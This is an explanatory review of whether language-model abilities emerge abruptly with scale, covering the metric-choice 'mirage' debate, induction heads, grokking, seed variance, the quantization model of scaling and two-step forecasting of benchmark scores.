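Ganguli and colleagues demonstrated the problem with an ability nobody had been looking for. They gave language models short descriptions of people arrested in Broward County, Florida, and asked them to predict whether each person would commit another crime. Their largest model, with 52 billion parameters, was right 63% of the time, close to the 66% achieved by COMPAS, a risk-scoring algorithm designed for this purpose. When the descriptions included race, the rate at which the model wrongly predicted another crime was 2.2 times as high for Black defendants as for white ones. Ganguli and colleagues think nobody should use language models for such predictions. They chose the example because the model had acquired both the ability and the bias without anyone intending it, and a developer would not have known about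 either without running this test.

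## The case that the jumps come from how ability is measured

In 2023, Schaeffer and two colleagues at Stanford called abilities that seem to emerge suddenly a mirage. They argued that a model's chance of getting each token right can improve smoothly with size while its published score jumps, because the scoring rule researchers chose turns steady gains into a sudden one. On this view, the original emergence plots are accurate, but the jumps in them come from the test.

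### From single tokens to whole answers

Exact match is a scoring rule that gives credit only if the whole answer is right. If the loss on a single token, written *ℓ*, falls smoothly as models grow, then the probability of the right token, *p* = *e*<sup>−*ℓ*</sup>, rises smoothly towards 1. An answer of *L* tokens is wholly right only if every token is right:

$$\text{exact match} \approx p^{L} = e^{-L\ell}$$

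For an answer of ten tokens, the formula gives these scores:

| Chance that each token is right | Loss per token | Chance that all ten are right | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.001 | 5 |
| 0.70 | 0.36 | 0.03 | 3 |
| 0.90 | 0.11 | 0.35 | 1 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.1 |

The step from 0.50 to 0.70 hardly changes the exact-match score, but the equal step from 0.70 to 0.90 raises it by 32 percentage points. For the same answers, a chart of the third column would show a flat line followed by a steep climb, while a chart of the last column would show steady improvement. The last column is roughly what Schaeffer and colleagues call token edit distance, the number of tokens someone would have to add, delete or change to correct the answer.

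The formula assumes that every token has the same chance of being right and that errors are independent. Schaeffer and colleagues concede in a footnote that errors are not independent. In a long sum, for example, a missed carry can spoil more than one digit. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) found that language models make more mistakes when their input includes their own earlier mistakes. If errors cluster like this, more answers will be entirely right than the formula predicts. In the extreme case, a model that gets 90% of tokens right could make all its errors in a tenth of its answers and score 90%, instead of the 35% the formula predicts. So the formula probably exaggerates how steep the climb is, though the general shape is the same.

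Multiple-choice tests can produce a jump in another way. The usual rule gives full credit if the model assigns its highest probability to the right option and none otherwise. Suppose four successively larger models give the right option on a two-option question probabilities of 0.40, 0.45, 0.49 and 0.51. The first three score zero and the fourth gets full marks. The Brier score, which for two options is the squared gap between 1 and the probability of the right option, would fall gradually from 0.36 to 0.24 (lower is better). Over a whole benchmark these flips tend to average out, so they can explain a jump in the overall score only if many questions are close to the tipping point at the same time.

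### Tests too small to register rare successes

The second cause Schaeffer and colleagues give is that small test sets cannot measure low success rates. A model with a one-in-a-thousand chance of a perfect answer will score zero on a 100-question test about nine times out of ten. It then looks the same on the chart as a model that can't do the task at all. They add that researchers usually have few large models to test, so there are few points on the part of the curve where the score rises.

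Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, found a way to measure very low success rates without writing more questions. They had a model attempt the same question up to about 100,000 times, stopping once it had produced one or two correct answers. If the first success comes on the 20,000th attempt, the estimated success rate is 1 in 20,000. Small models had success rates of around 1 in 100,000, and these rates rose steadily with model size. One of the tasks was naming films from emojis, a standard example of emergence. They removed films whose titles are common words, such as *It*, because a model could produce those by luck. The method does not work for multiple-choice questions, where guessing succeeds a quarter or half of the time.

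### Three tests of the explanation

Schaeffer and colleagues first tested four GPT-3 models on multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit numbers. Under exact match, the models' scores made the familiar leap on answers of four or five digits. When they rescored the same answers by token edit distance, the improvement looked smooth. They also generated more test questions and found that even the smallest model got some answers exactly right. Exact-match scores fell roughly geometrically with answer length, as the formula predicts.

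This is good evidence that the scoring rule matters, but weaker evidence that the underlying improvement is smooth. The four models had 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. The largest was 26 times the size of the next largest, and the results don't show how performance changed between those two sizes.

The formula also doesn't explain why the chance of a right token rose so quickly. GPT-3's accuracy on three-digit addition jumped from 8% to 80% between its two largest versions. By the formula, the total loss on a typical answer must have fallen from about 2.5 to about 0.2, or by roughly 90%. The larger model used 14 times as much compute, which by Kaplan and colleagues' scaling law would lower the loss on ordinary text by only about 12%. So the model improved far faster at addition than at predicting text in general. Exact match made the improvement look more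 dramatic, but it did not create this difference. Schaeffer and colleagues' argument requires only that the loss on addition fall smoothly, not that it follow the general law. But if it doesn't follow that law, the law can't be what makes the improvement predictable.

Their second test used published results from BIG-bench. If emergence is a property of the model and the task, it should appear under any reasonable metric. Using the benchmark's own score for detecting leaps, they found possible emergence under at most 5 of its 39 preferred metrics. In Wei's hand-sorted list, emergent abilities appeared under only four metrics, and two of these, exact match and multiple-choice grading, accounted for more than 92% of the abilities. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often BIG-bench uses those two metrics. If it uses them for most tasks, they would account for most of the emergent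 abilities even if the choice of metric had nothing to do with emergence.

Another check avoids this problem by changing only the metric. When Schaeffer and colleagues took tasks on which Google's LaMDA models had shown a leap under multiple-choice grading and rescored them with the Brier score, the leaps disappeared. They also warned that BIG-bench has at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics and about 10 model families, which makes nearly 90,000 combinations, and that a few of these would probably look like breakthroughs by chance alone.

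For the third test, they deliberately produced jumps in vision models, where researchers had not reported any. They trained small networks to compress and then reconstruct photographs, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they instead counted an image as reconstructed only if its error was below a fixed cutoff, the ability to reconstruct images seemed to appear suddenly. They got a similar result with networks that classify handwritten characters when they gave credit only if a network classified every image in a series correctly. These experiments show that a scoring rule can create a jump, but they can't show how many of the jumps in language models came about this way.

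The paper concludes, more modestly than its title suggests, that some previously claimed emergent abilities appear to be mirages, and it explicitly leaves room for real ones. Schaeffer went further in an interview for Stanford HAI's *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2023), saying of artificial general intelligence that "if it emerges, we should be able to see it coming."

### Exact success is often the point

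Wei accepts that some jumps disappear under other metrics but thinks this does little to reduce their importance. Someone who asks a chatbot for 15 + 23 wants 38. An answer of 37 may be closer than −2.591, but partial credit for it would be arbitrary and would not help the user. Edit distance is also arbitrary. If the right answer is 5,821, it scores 5,822 and 4,821 equally because each has one wrong digit, although the second is off by a thousand.

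Wei thinks a smooth substitute metric would be valuable if it let researchers predict the score they care about, but in 2023 he had seen no substantial evidence that one did. In the original emergence work, the loss on correct answers improved even among small models that scored no better than chance, but researchers could not tell from this when the scores would rise. Although Hu and colleagues support the point about small test sets, they agree with Wei that smoother metrics do not explain a sudden increase in exact match.

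Schaeffer and colleagues could fairly respond that they set out to explain the increase, and that the formula does so. The two sides are partly answering different questions. Partial credit is useful evidence of whether a model's outputs changed abruptly. But whether the model abruptly became useful depends on what people need from it, and for arithmetic, exact match is the better measure.

Wei also disputes the evidence about the outputs. On one BIG-bench task, converting text to the phonetic alphabet, even the loss has a large kink that breaks the earlier trend. On some tasks, metrics that give partial credit rise sharply at the same model size as exact match. Wei also replotted one set of results on a linear horizontal axis to answer critics who blamed the logarithmic scale, and the rise between 7 and 13 billion parameters remained.

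### Abilities that stay at chance under smoother scores

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) provide more systematic evidence in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They trained more than 30 models on the same mixture of English and Chinese text and plotted the models' test scores against pretraining loss instead of size. Models with the same loss did about equally well, whether they were small and trained for a long time or larger and trained briefly. On eight of the twelve test sets, scores improved from the start as loss fell. On the other four, scores stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, then began to climb. These four were MMLU, a similar Chinese exam called C-Eval, and English and Chinese versions of the GSM8K maths problems.

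Du and colleagues then rescored the two exams with continuous metrics. The average probability of the right option also stayed flat until the threshold. The Brier score improved before the threshold, but they argue that this was not real progress on the exam. With four options, a model that always puts all its probability on option A gets a Brier score of 1.5, summed over the options. A model that gives each option 25% gets 0.75. Lower is better, so the second model looks twice as good, yet neither has learned anything about the questions. A model should therefore get no credit for its Brier score until that score falls below 0.75.

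They apply the same reasoning to the LaMDA results. If Schaeffer and colleagues divided the score by the number of options, as the plotted values suggest, only the largest LaMDA model beat a uniform guesser on the four tasks shown. The smooth curve would then mostly reflect small models learning to guess less confidently. This is a serious problem for the most direct test on BIG-bench, and it applies to other smooth metrics too. The probability of a right answer can rise because a model has learned what answers generally look like, which makes wrong answers more probable too.

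Du and colleagues' evidence has gaps. They used continuous metrics only for the two exams, so the thresholds on the maths problems rest on exact-match scoring, and the formula applies best to problems with several steps, like these. Scores also climb gradually after the threshold, so they found a point where improvement starts rather than a sudden jump to high scores. The value of 2.2 does not carry over to models trained on other text. They also note that still larger models may have no further thresholds.

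Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, got mixed results from 56 publicly available models. They used a version of the Brier score that depends only on the probability of the right option relative to the others, which avoids part of the problem that Du and colleagues identified. Under this score, the jump in Persian question answering, one of the original examples of emergence, became smooth, but scores on MMLU and BIG-bench arithmetic still rose sharply.

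Several later studies have also found abrupt changes without all-or-nothing scoring. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) reports sharp rises in the probability of the correct token, during training and from one model size to the next. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026), models switched abruptly between ways of answering during pretraining, and the switches appeared even when the researchers measured the gap between the probabilities of right and wrong answers. The same models' scores on ten common datasets were stable, so general noise in the tests is unlikely to explain the switches.

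Chance in training can also produce a jump. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) describes small networks that learned addition and were then tested on longer numbers. The researchers trained many copies that differed only in their seed, the random starting point of a training run. At many sizes, the copies split into a group that did well and a group that did badly. As model size increased, performance therefore improved smoothly with some seeds and abruptly with others, on the same task and metric.

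*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 review, concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported cases of emergence but not all. That seems right, but the number of cases it explains is unknown because nobody has rescored all the claimed abilities with suitable metrics on models closely spaced in size.

### Scores that fall before they rise

Exact match alone cannot explain why scores on some tasks fall before they rise as models grow. Under the formula, the score rises whenever the chance of a right token rises, so a falling score means the answers got worse in some way.

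Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, tested Google's PaLM models on eleven tasks from a contest to find tasks on which larger language models do worse. The largest PaLM model was trained with about five times as much compute as any model in the contest. As model size increased, performance fell and then rose on six tasks, kept falling on four, and rose throughout on one.

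They suggest that such tasks contain an easier "distractor" task. The smallest models can do neither task, so they guess. Medium-sized models learn the distractor, which leads them to wrong answers, and the largest learn to ignore it. Wu and Lo give a plausible example from MMLU, a physics question about where heat "doesn't flow". On average, small models gave the lowest probability to the right answer and favoured one that would have been right without the word "doesn't".

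Wu and Lo think a similar effect explains some flat stretches in emergence charts. They sorted questions by difficulty and found that as small models grew, they got worse at the hard questions but at first got better at the easy ones, so the two trends roughly cancelled out. Performance on the easy questions then dipped, and the overall score took off at about the point where it began to recover. If they are right, a flat overall score can hide large changes, which supports Schaeffer and colleagues' warning against reading too much into one. But Schaeffer and colleagues' explanation assumes steady improvement, which Wu and Lo did not find.

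Wei doubts that any change of metric would make U-shaped curves smooth, but these curves are weak evidence of sudden ability. Wei, Kim and colleagues had only four sizes of PaLM, and on several tasks the largest was still close to chance or no better than the smallest. GPT-4 reversed a decline on Hindsight Neglect, a task about judging whether a bet was sensible regardless of how it turned out. However, *Inverse Scaling* (2023) questions whether GPT-4 belongs to the same series as the models before it. If it does not, we cannot attribute the reversal to scale.

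### Why a smooth score may give little warning

Even if Schaeffer and colleagues were right about every reported case, people could still be surprised by what new models can do. Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023) compares a model to an athlete learning to jump a one-metre hurdle. The athlete's jumps get higher gradually with training, but the chance of clearing the hurdle rises steeply once they get near one metre. Many practical tasks have a similar threshold, because one wrong step in a long chain of reasoning can ruin the result.

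Sinha and colleagues turn the exact-match formula around to ask how long a task a model can finish. If each step succeeds with probability *p*, the number of steps that it can complete with a success rate of *s* is

$$H = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

A model that gets 90% of steps right can complete a task of about 7 steps half the time. At 99% it can manage 69 steps, and at 99.9% about 693. On a test of single steps, the improvement from 99% to 99.9% is less than one percentage point and looks like a benchmark levelling off. For someone automating a 500-step job, the same improvement changes the result from almost certain failure to success more often than not.

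Their experiments show why the formula is hard to use for forecasting. The researchers gave models a list of words, each with a number attached, and asked them to keep a running total as new words arrived. Nearly all the models got the first step right almost every time. But among models that answered without writing out their reasoning, even the best fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns, partly because earlier errors led to more errors. Models that reasoned before answering largely avoided this, and GPT-5 completed more than 2,100 steps in a single turn. A forecaster with only the first-step scores would have missed both the early failures and how much reasoning helped.

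A forecaster who wants to predict a threshold needs a smooth measure that tracks the ability, and must know how many steps the task involves and how reliable each step must be. This is feasible for adding numbers. But Windows on Theory points out that people may not know how to divide a complex task into predictable parts until someone has done it, and breaking into a computer network may be such a task. The experiments show that a warning sign may exist, but it is useful only if someone has thought to measure it. Schaeffer's claim that we should see general intelligence coming therefore does not follow from them.

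Small test sets also make a score of zero less reassuring. A model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts will usually fail every question on a 100-question safety test. But an attacker who can run it 10,000 times should expect about ten successes, and can find them if it is easy to check whether an attempt worked.

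## Whether skills form abruptly inside a network

A better metric can show whether a model's answers improve smoothly, but not whether the mechanism that produces them develops smoothly. A network might build that mechanism slowly and show the skill only at the end, or it might acquire the whole mechanism within a small part of its training. To find out which, researchers save copies of the network, called checkpoints, at intervals during training and compare their internals.

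Most of this work concerns attention heads. Nearly all large language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers that each contain several attention heads. As the model processes a token, each head gives a weight to every earlier token and copies information from those with high weights. These weights, called the head's attention pattern, tend to be roughly even at first and become concentrated on fewer tokens during training.

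### Induction heads

An induction head continues a pattern that has already occurred in the text. If "Dursley" followed "Mrs" earlier, the head raises the probability of "Dursley" at the next "Mrs". This takes two heads in different layers. The first adds to each token a record of the token before it. The second, the induction head itself, uses these records to find the token that followed the earlier "Mrs". The method also works on random tokens, so it is a general procedure, not a memorised list of phrases.

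Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, followed 34 transformers through training. In those with more than one layer, induction heads formed in a narrow window, between about 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens. In the same window the models became much better at using earlier text, measured by how much lower the loss was on the 500th token of a passage than on the 50th. This difference rose from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 and then stayed there, which means the right token typically went from being at most 16% more probable at the later position to being about 50% more probable.

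The change shows up in the overall training loss as a small bump, a stretch when the loss falls faster than it did just before. Most abilities that interest people, such as arithmetic, affect too few tokens to be seen there, but this one is visible because repetition is so common in text. The new ability also causes some mistakes. On the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*, the models got better at completing the repeated name "Dursleys" but worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

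The matching timing could be a coincidence, so Olsson and colleagues also intervened. One-layer models cannot link two heads in sequence, and they showed neither induction heads nor the bump. When the researchers changed the design so that a single head could also use the previous token, one-layer models gained the ability and deeper models gained it earlier. In small models built only from attention layers, removing the induction heads eliminated almost all of the benefit the models got from earlier text. For large models, the researchers had no removal tests and only about 15 checkpoints, so that evidence is only correlational.

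A network can partly learn a task before its performance improves abruptly. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) describes a small network that had to label an item by matching it to one of two labelled examples. The network first learned to pick randomly between the two examples' labels, which is better than picking among all five possible labels. Its loss then fell abruptly to almost zero as induction heads formed.

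### Grokking

In grokking, a network memorises its training examples and only much later begins to get new ones right. Power, Burda and colleagues first reported this in *Grokking* (2022), in networks with about 400,000 parameters that learned to fill in arithmetic tables. One task was division modulo 97, in which numbers wrap round after 96 as hours do after 12. The network trained on half of the table, with each number shown as an arbitrary symbol. It got almost all of that half right within 1,000 training steps. It got hardly any of the other half right until step 100,000, and it needed close to a million steps to do as well there as on the first half.

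Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what happens inside such a network. They trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers, *a* and *b*, modulo 113, using 30% of the possible pairs. The finished network treats each number as a position on a circle and adds by rotating. Its score for each possible answer *c* is roughly a weighted sum of five waves:

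$$\text{score}(c) \approx \sum_{k} w_k \cos\left(\frac{2\pi k\,(a+b-c)}{113}\right), \qquad k = 14, 35, 41, 42, 52$$

For example, 60 + 70 is 130, or 17 modulo 113. For *c* = 17 all five cosines equal 1, so with equal weights the score is 5. For *c* = 18 they are 0.71, −0.37, −0.65, −0.69 and −0.97, and the score is about −2. The waves reinforce each other only at the right answer. When Nanda and colleagues removed these five frequencies from the network's output, the network did no better than chance. Removing all the others slightly improved its performance.

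Once they knew the finished method, they could look for traces of it in earlier checkpoints. During the first 1,400 passes through the training data, the network memorised the training pairs. From then until about pass 9,400, its loss hardly changed on either those pairs or new ones. But removing the five frequencies increasingly damaged its performance on the training pairs, so it was gradually relying more on the rotation method. Performance on new pairs jumped only later, between passes 9,400 and 14,000, as the network lost its memorised answers. It probably lost them because of weight decay, a training rule that keeps shrinking the weights, since the rotation method works with smaller weights than memorisation does.

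This is the clearest demonstration that a result can appear suddenly without a sudden change inside the network. However, *Understanding AI from the Inside* explains that researchers usually derive such measures of hidden progress from the finished mechanism and then apply them to earlier checkpoints. Someone watching the network for the first time would not have known which five frequencies to look for. The explanation also may not cover every case of grokking. Nanda and colleagues' networks never grokked without weight decay or something similar, but Power and colleagues' division network grokked without any weight decay.

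The long delay also seems to depend more on how researchers train the network than on the skill itself. Power and colleagues found that with larger training sets, performance on new examples lagged less behind performance on the training examples. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) produced grokking on images, language and molecules, and eliminated it on arithmetic tasks.

### Change during training and change with size

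When induction heads form, the training loss falls suddenly, a pattern researchers call abrupt learning. In grokking, the training loss is already low, and the sudden improvement is on new examples.

Grokking is probably less relevant to pretraining, because the model keeps seeing varied text and has no small, fixed set of examples to memorise first. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) reports that wave-like representations of numbers, similar to those Nanda and colleagues had found, developed smoothly in language models from the start of pretraining. In the paper's experiments with transformers trained only on three-digit addition, one run grokked, while another that differed only in its seed stayed at chance on new sums.

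All of these changes happen during the training of a single model, whereas the charts in the dispute over emergence compare finished models of different sizes. An ability can form suddenly in training without jumping from one model size to the next. Induction heads, for example, form abruptly in both small and large transformers with at least two layers, and their benefit is about the same at every size. A chart of finished models would therefore show a nearly flat line, even though each model had acquired the ability suddenly.

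A change during training can cause a jump in ability with model size if larger models reach it sooner. In *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026), models had to compare two named things. All of them began with a shortcut based on how common the names were, then moved to one based on the names' position. The models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters never got further. The 13-billion model switched to the correct method after about 1 trillion training tokens, and the 32-billion model after about 400 billion. If training had stopped at 600 billion tokens, the size threshold for learning the correct method would have seemed to lie between 13 and 32 billion parameters, but with longer training it seems to lie between 7 and 13 billion.

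### Runs that differ only by chance

Charts of ability against size usually show one training run per size, and the outcome of that run can depend on luck. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, which first appeared in 2025 as *Distributional Scaling Laws for Emergent Capabilities*, reports 200 addition runs at each size, trained on numbers of up to 35 digits and tested on 40-digit numbers. The runs split into a cluster of successes and a cluster of failures.

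An average conceals such clusters. Suppose that every successful run scores 90% and every failed run scores zero, and that the share of successful runs at four sizes is 10%, 30%, 60% and 90%. The average score then rises steadily:

| Model size | Share of runs that succeed | Average score | Most common score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest | 10% | 9% | 0% |
| Second | 30% | 27% | 0% |
| Third | 60% | 54% | 90% |
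| Largest | 90% | 81% | 90% |

No run scores close to 27% or 54%. With only one run per size, a researcher would probably see a jump, but the size at which it appeared would depend on the seeds.

The real results looked much like this. The average score and the share of successful runs rose fairly gradually, while the most common score jumped. There was also a true threshold: no run succeeded until the networks had three layers, or two attention heads per layer, at which point several runs succeeded at once. But most runs succeeded only at sizes well above this minimum, which is where the threshold would usually have appeared on a chart of single runs.

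All-or-nothing scoring does not explain the clusters, because they remained when the researchers scored each answer by the loss on its worst token, a measure with no pass mark. Schaeffer and colleagues' argument therefore does not cover this case, but Wei and colleagues' thresholds also look less secure, because a model that lacks an ability may have had an unlucky training run rather than being too small.

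Training large language models hundreds of times would be far too expensive, so the researchers instead took small Qwen2.5 models, reset the last attention layer and the output layer to random values, and trained 80 such copies further on a mixture of news and MMLU exam questions. When 10% of the mixture was exam questions, copies of the 0.5-billion-parameter model split into two groups. One scored near zero because it did not answer in the multiple-choice format, and the other scored 25% or more. All copies of the 1.5-billion-parameter model scored around 25% or better. Since guessing earns 25%, the skill that appeared abruptly was mostly picking one of the four options rather than knowing which was correct.

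A grammar experiment produced an even sharper split. Small transformers learned to turn statements into questions from examples that fitted both the real rule of English and a simpler rule based on word order. On test sentences where the two rules gave different answers, most of the larger, six-layer networks scored 100% and some scored zero. Three-layer networks mostly scored around 70%, because they followed neither rule consistently.

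### Bringing a skill out early

In June 2026, *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* linked this randomness to attention heads. The researchers studied Pythia, a family of open language models with many saved checkpoints, at five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds per size. In one task, the prompt gave a sequence, then repeated all but the last item, which the model had to supply. All ten runs at 160 million and at 410 million parameters learned to do this, but some of the smaller models never did. Larger models learned it earlier on average, though runs of the same size learned it at very different times. In the run the researchers plotted, the probability of the right token rose sharply between two neighbouring checkpoints.

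To find what caused the skill to appear, the researchers took the last checkpoint without it and the first one with it, and gave both the same prompt. In the earlier model, they replaced the attention patterns of up to 16 heads with those from the later model, without changing the earlier model's weights. This recovered most of the later model's performance. One of the heads attended to the previous token and another copied an earlier token, much like the two heads that work together in an induction circuit. The researchers got similar results when models had to complete a repeated word, continue a numbered list, or predict which of two people a sentence would name next.

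The test is strong evidence that the earlier model already had most of what the skill required and mainly lacked the right attention patterns. But it brought the skill forward by only one checkpoint, and it does not show how gradually the other parts had formed. The researchers also found that the skill appeared at different steps for different prompts within the same task, so an average over many prompts would rise less steeply than the curve for any one of them.

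Artificial tasks suggest why these patterns arrive suddenly. In one, each output bit was 1 if an odd number of three particular input bits were 1, and the network had to discover which three of the 16 inputs mattered. The loss fell in steps as the network found the right inputs for one output after another. Knowing two of the three bits is no more help in predicting the output than knowing none, so finding only some of the right inputs doesn't improve the score, whatever the scoring rule. When the researchers nudged the attention heads towards the right inputs, the loss fell smoothly and the network learned almost immediately.

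Longer inputs make the search harder. In a second artificial task, each cell in a row depended on a few neighbouring cells in the row before. When the rows had 512 cells, networks made no progress within 10,000 steps. With the same kind of nudge, they began to improve after about 100 steps, regardless of row length.

The order in which skills appear may be more regular than their timing. *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers* (2026) reports on six model sizes with three seeds each. The point at which a model learned a hard task typically varied by 300 to 3,600 training steps between seeds, but easy tasks came early and hard ones late in every run. A measure of how many independent directions the network's internal representations use also changed before the model learned each hard task. This is limited evidence of a connection, since anything that changes early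 in training will come before tasks that models learn late.

### How abrupt skills could add up to a smooth curve

Because most skills affect so few tokens, a network can learn each one abruptly without noticeably changing its overall loss. To explain why the loss also follows a power law, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, propose that a network's knowledge consists of indivisible units called quanta. In their model, a network has either learned a unit or not, and it learns the most useful units first. How often each unit is needed to predict text follows a power law, so a few units are very common and a great many are rare.

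Suppose, for example, that each token depends on exactly one skill, and that the loss on that token is 2 before the model learns the skill and 0 afterwards. Let the share of tokens that depend on the *k*-th most common skill be proportional to 1/*k*². The most common skill then accounts for 61% of tokens, the second for 15% and the tenth for 0.6%.

| Skills learned | Loss on tokens that need the tenth skill | Average loss on all tokens |
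|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.78 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.48 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.27 |
| 8 | 2 | 0.14 |
| 16 | 0 | 0.07 |
| 32 | 0 | 0.04 |

When the model learns the tenth skill, the middle column falls from 2 to 0 in a single step, which lowers the average by only about 0.01. After the first few skills, the average roughly halves each time the number of skills doubles, so it follows a power law. In general, if the share of tokens that need skill *k* is proportional to *k*<sup>−(*α*+1)</sup>, then the avoidable loss remaining after *n* skills is roughly proportional to *n*<sup>−*α*</sup>. If every skill takes up about the same number of parameters, loss follows the same power law in model size. The sum above uses *α* = 1. For the Pythia models, Michaud and colleagues measured an *α* of about 0.083, which means that doubling the size removes only about 6% of the avoidable loss.

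"The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling" showed that many abrupt gains in skill can average out to a smooth curve. Small networks were trained on 500 puzzles that appeared at different frequencies. The networks learned each puzzle abruptly, but their average loss followed a smooth power law. Induction heads fit this explanation because the skill they provide is used so often that learning it visibly lowers the average loss.

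The evidence from real language is weaker. Michaud and colleagues tracked the loss on individual tokens across Pythia models with 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters. On some tokens the loss dropped at one size, but on most it improved at several sizes. They suggest that most tokens depend on many skills at once. That is possible, but it makes the theory hard to refute, because almost any smooth curve could be the sum of enough small steps. Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that a gradual process might be the simpler explanation, and that with only one run per size, some of the sharp drops could be noise.

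They also looked for individual skills by grouping tokens according to which weights the model would need to adjust to predict them better. In one group, predicting the tokens meant continuing a numbered sequence, a skill that later appeared abruptly in the 2026 attention study. Group sizes fell off at roughly the rate the theory predicts, though the measurement was very uncertain.

*Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) finds that the theory predicts the effect of model size well but usually underestimates how quickly loss falls during training. The paper proposes a rival "Domino" model, in which a network learns skills one after another. This model fits some published results better. Both models treat skills as discrete, and neither fully describes how loss falls in practice.

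### Which skills, and in how large a model

The best evidence for real transitions comes from skills that depend on finding particular earlier tokens, such as continuing a repeated pattern or a numbered list. Researchers have seen the mechanisms for these skills appear within a short part of training. They could remove a skill by removing its mechanism, or elicit the skill by inserting the mechanism. They did this only in small models, with up to 410 million parameters.

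Even there, whether a change looks abrupt depends on how often researchers measure the model. Pythia's later checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, and the model trains on about 2 billion tokens between them. That is less than 1% of its training, so the change is fast in practical terms, but a mechanism that grew steadily over a billion tokens would still seem to appear all at once.

Other skills develop gradually, and researchers disagree about what makes the difference. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) tested when, during one training run, a simple classifier could read various features from the model's internal activity. Moral and emotional distinctions that depended on a single word became readable within one 1,000-step interval. Grammar, and moral distinctions that depended on several words together, became readable more slowly. This suggests that models learn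 single-word cues suddenly and combinations gradually. The attention results show nearly the opposite, since the skills that form abruptly there are those that connect one token to another. The two kinds of study measure different things, because information can be readable inside a network before the network uses it. Still, nobody can yet tell from a description of a skill whether it will form abruptly.

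The evidence for large models is thin. Olsson and colleagues' results for these models are correlational, and the comparison study shows that models with 13 and 32 billion parameters changed their method but doesn't show that the new mechanism formed suddenly. These studies also cover pretraining and small artificial tasks, not the reinforcement learning behind many recent gains. A complex skill such as finding flaws in software probably draws on many simpler ones. On Michaud and colleagues' account, it would improve suddenly as models grow only if it depended on a single unit, or if all the units it needed appeared at about the same model size.

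## Whether new abilities can be predicted from smaller models

Wei and colleagues call an ability emergent only if extrapolation from smaller models would not have predicted it. If a method could reliably forecast new abilities, fewer of them would therefore count as emergent, even if their scores still rose steeply.

This also makes emergence depend on how good forecasters are. An ability that surprised researchers in 2022 might not count as emergent once someone finds a better way to predict it.

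### From compute to loss, and from loss to a score

Many forecasters work in two steps, because loss is easier to predict than a test score. Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, first predict a model's loss on the right answers to a test's questions. For this they use the same formula in parameters and training tokens that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted to ordinary text. They then convert the predicted loss, *L*, into accuracy with an S-shaped curve:

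$$\text{accuracy}(L) = b + \frac{a}{1 + e^{\,k(L - L_0)}}$$

Here *b* is roughly the score from guessing, *a* is the most a model can gain above that, *L*<sub>0</sub> is the loss at which it has made half that gain, and *k* sets how steep the curve is.

The curves were fitted to results from 16 small models with 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters. Training all 16 took about 1% of the compute used to train the two target models, which had 7 and 13 billion parameters. The forecasts were within two percentage points of the actual scores on four of eight tests, including MMLU, and about four points off on average across all eight.

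Either step can go wrong. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the first step's forecast of the 7-billion-parameter model's loss was off by 7%. The second step's forecast of its accuracy would have been off by 7.6% even with the correct loss, and the accuracy forecast from both steps together was off by 16.9%. Errors can also cancel, so a good final forecast is weak evidence that both steps worked. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the steps were off by 11.4% and 4.3%, but the final forecast was off by only 1.8%.

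For emergence, the second step is the bigger problem. Suppose that guessing earns 25%, a perfect score is possible, *L*<sub>0</sub> is 1.0 and *k* is 10:

| Loss on the right answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1.6 | 25.2% |
| 1.4 | 26.3% |
| 1.2 | 33.9% |
| 1.0 | 62.5% |
| 0.8 | 91.1% |

If all the small models have losses of 1.4 or more, their scores differ by about one percentage point. On a test of 1,000 questions, chance typically shifts a score by more than that, so a forecaster can't tell where scores will start to climb or how steeply. Even a forecaster who knew the whole curve would need a precise estimate of the larger model's loss, because in the middle of the climb a loss of 0.9 gives a score of 80% and a loss of 1.1 gives 45%.

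Bhagia and colleagues partly avoided this problem by choosing a test format in which small models already do better than chance. They counted a question as correct if the model gave a higher probability to the text of the right answer than to the text of the others. When the model must instead pick a letter from A to D, scores stay at chance until it has several billion parameters. The researchers largely left forecasts for that format to future work.

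### OpenAI's forecast for GPT-4

An earlier forecast covered a much larger gap in compute. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the company predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of its compute. It made this prediction shortly after training began, and the actual loss came very close to it.

OpenAI also forecast how well GPT-4 would write short Python programs, using a benchmark called HumanEval and models with at most a thousandth of the compute. The quantity it predicted was the average logarithm of the pass rate, the share of a model's attempts at a problem that work. It fitted a power law in compute *C*, with constants *α* and *k*:

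$$-\,\text{mean}\big[\log(\text{pass rate})\big] = \alpha\, C^{-k}$$

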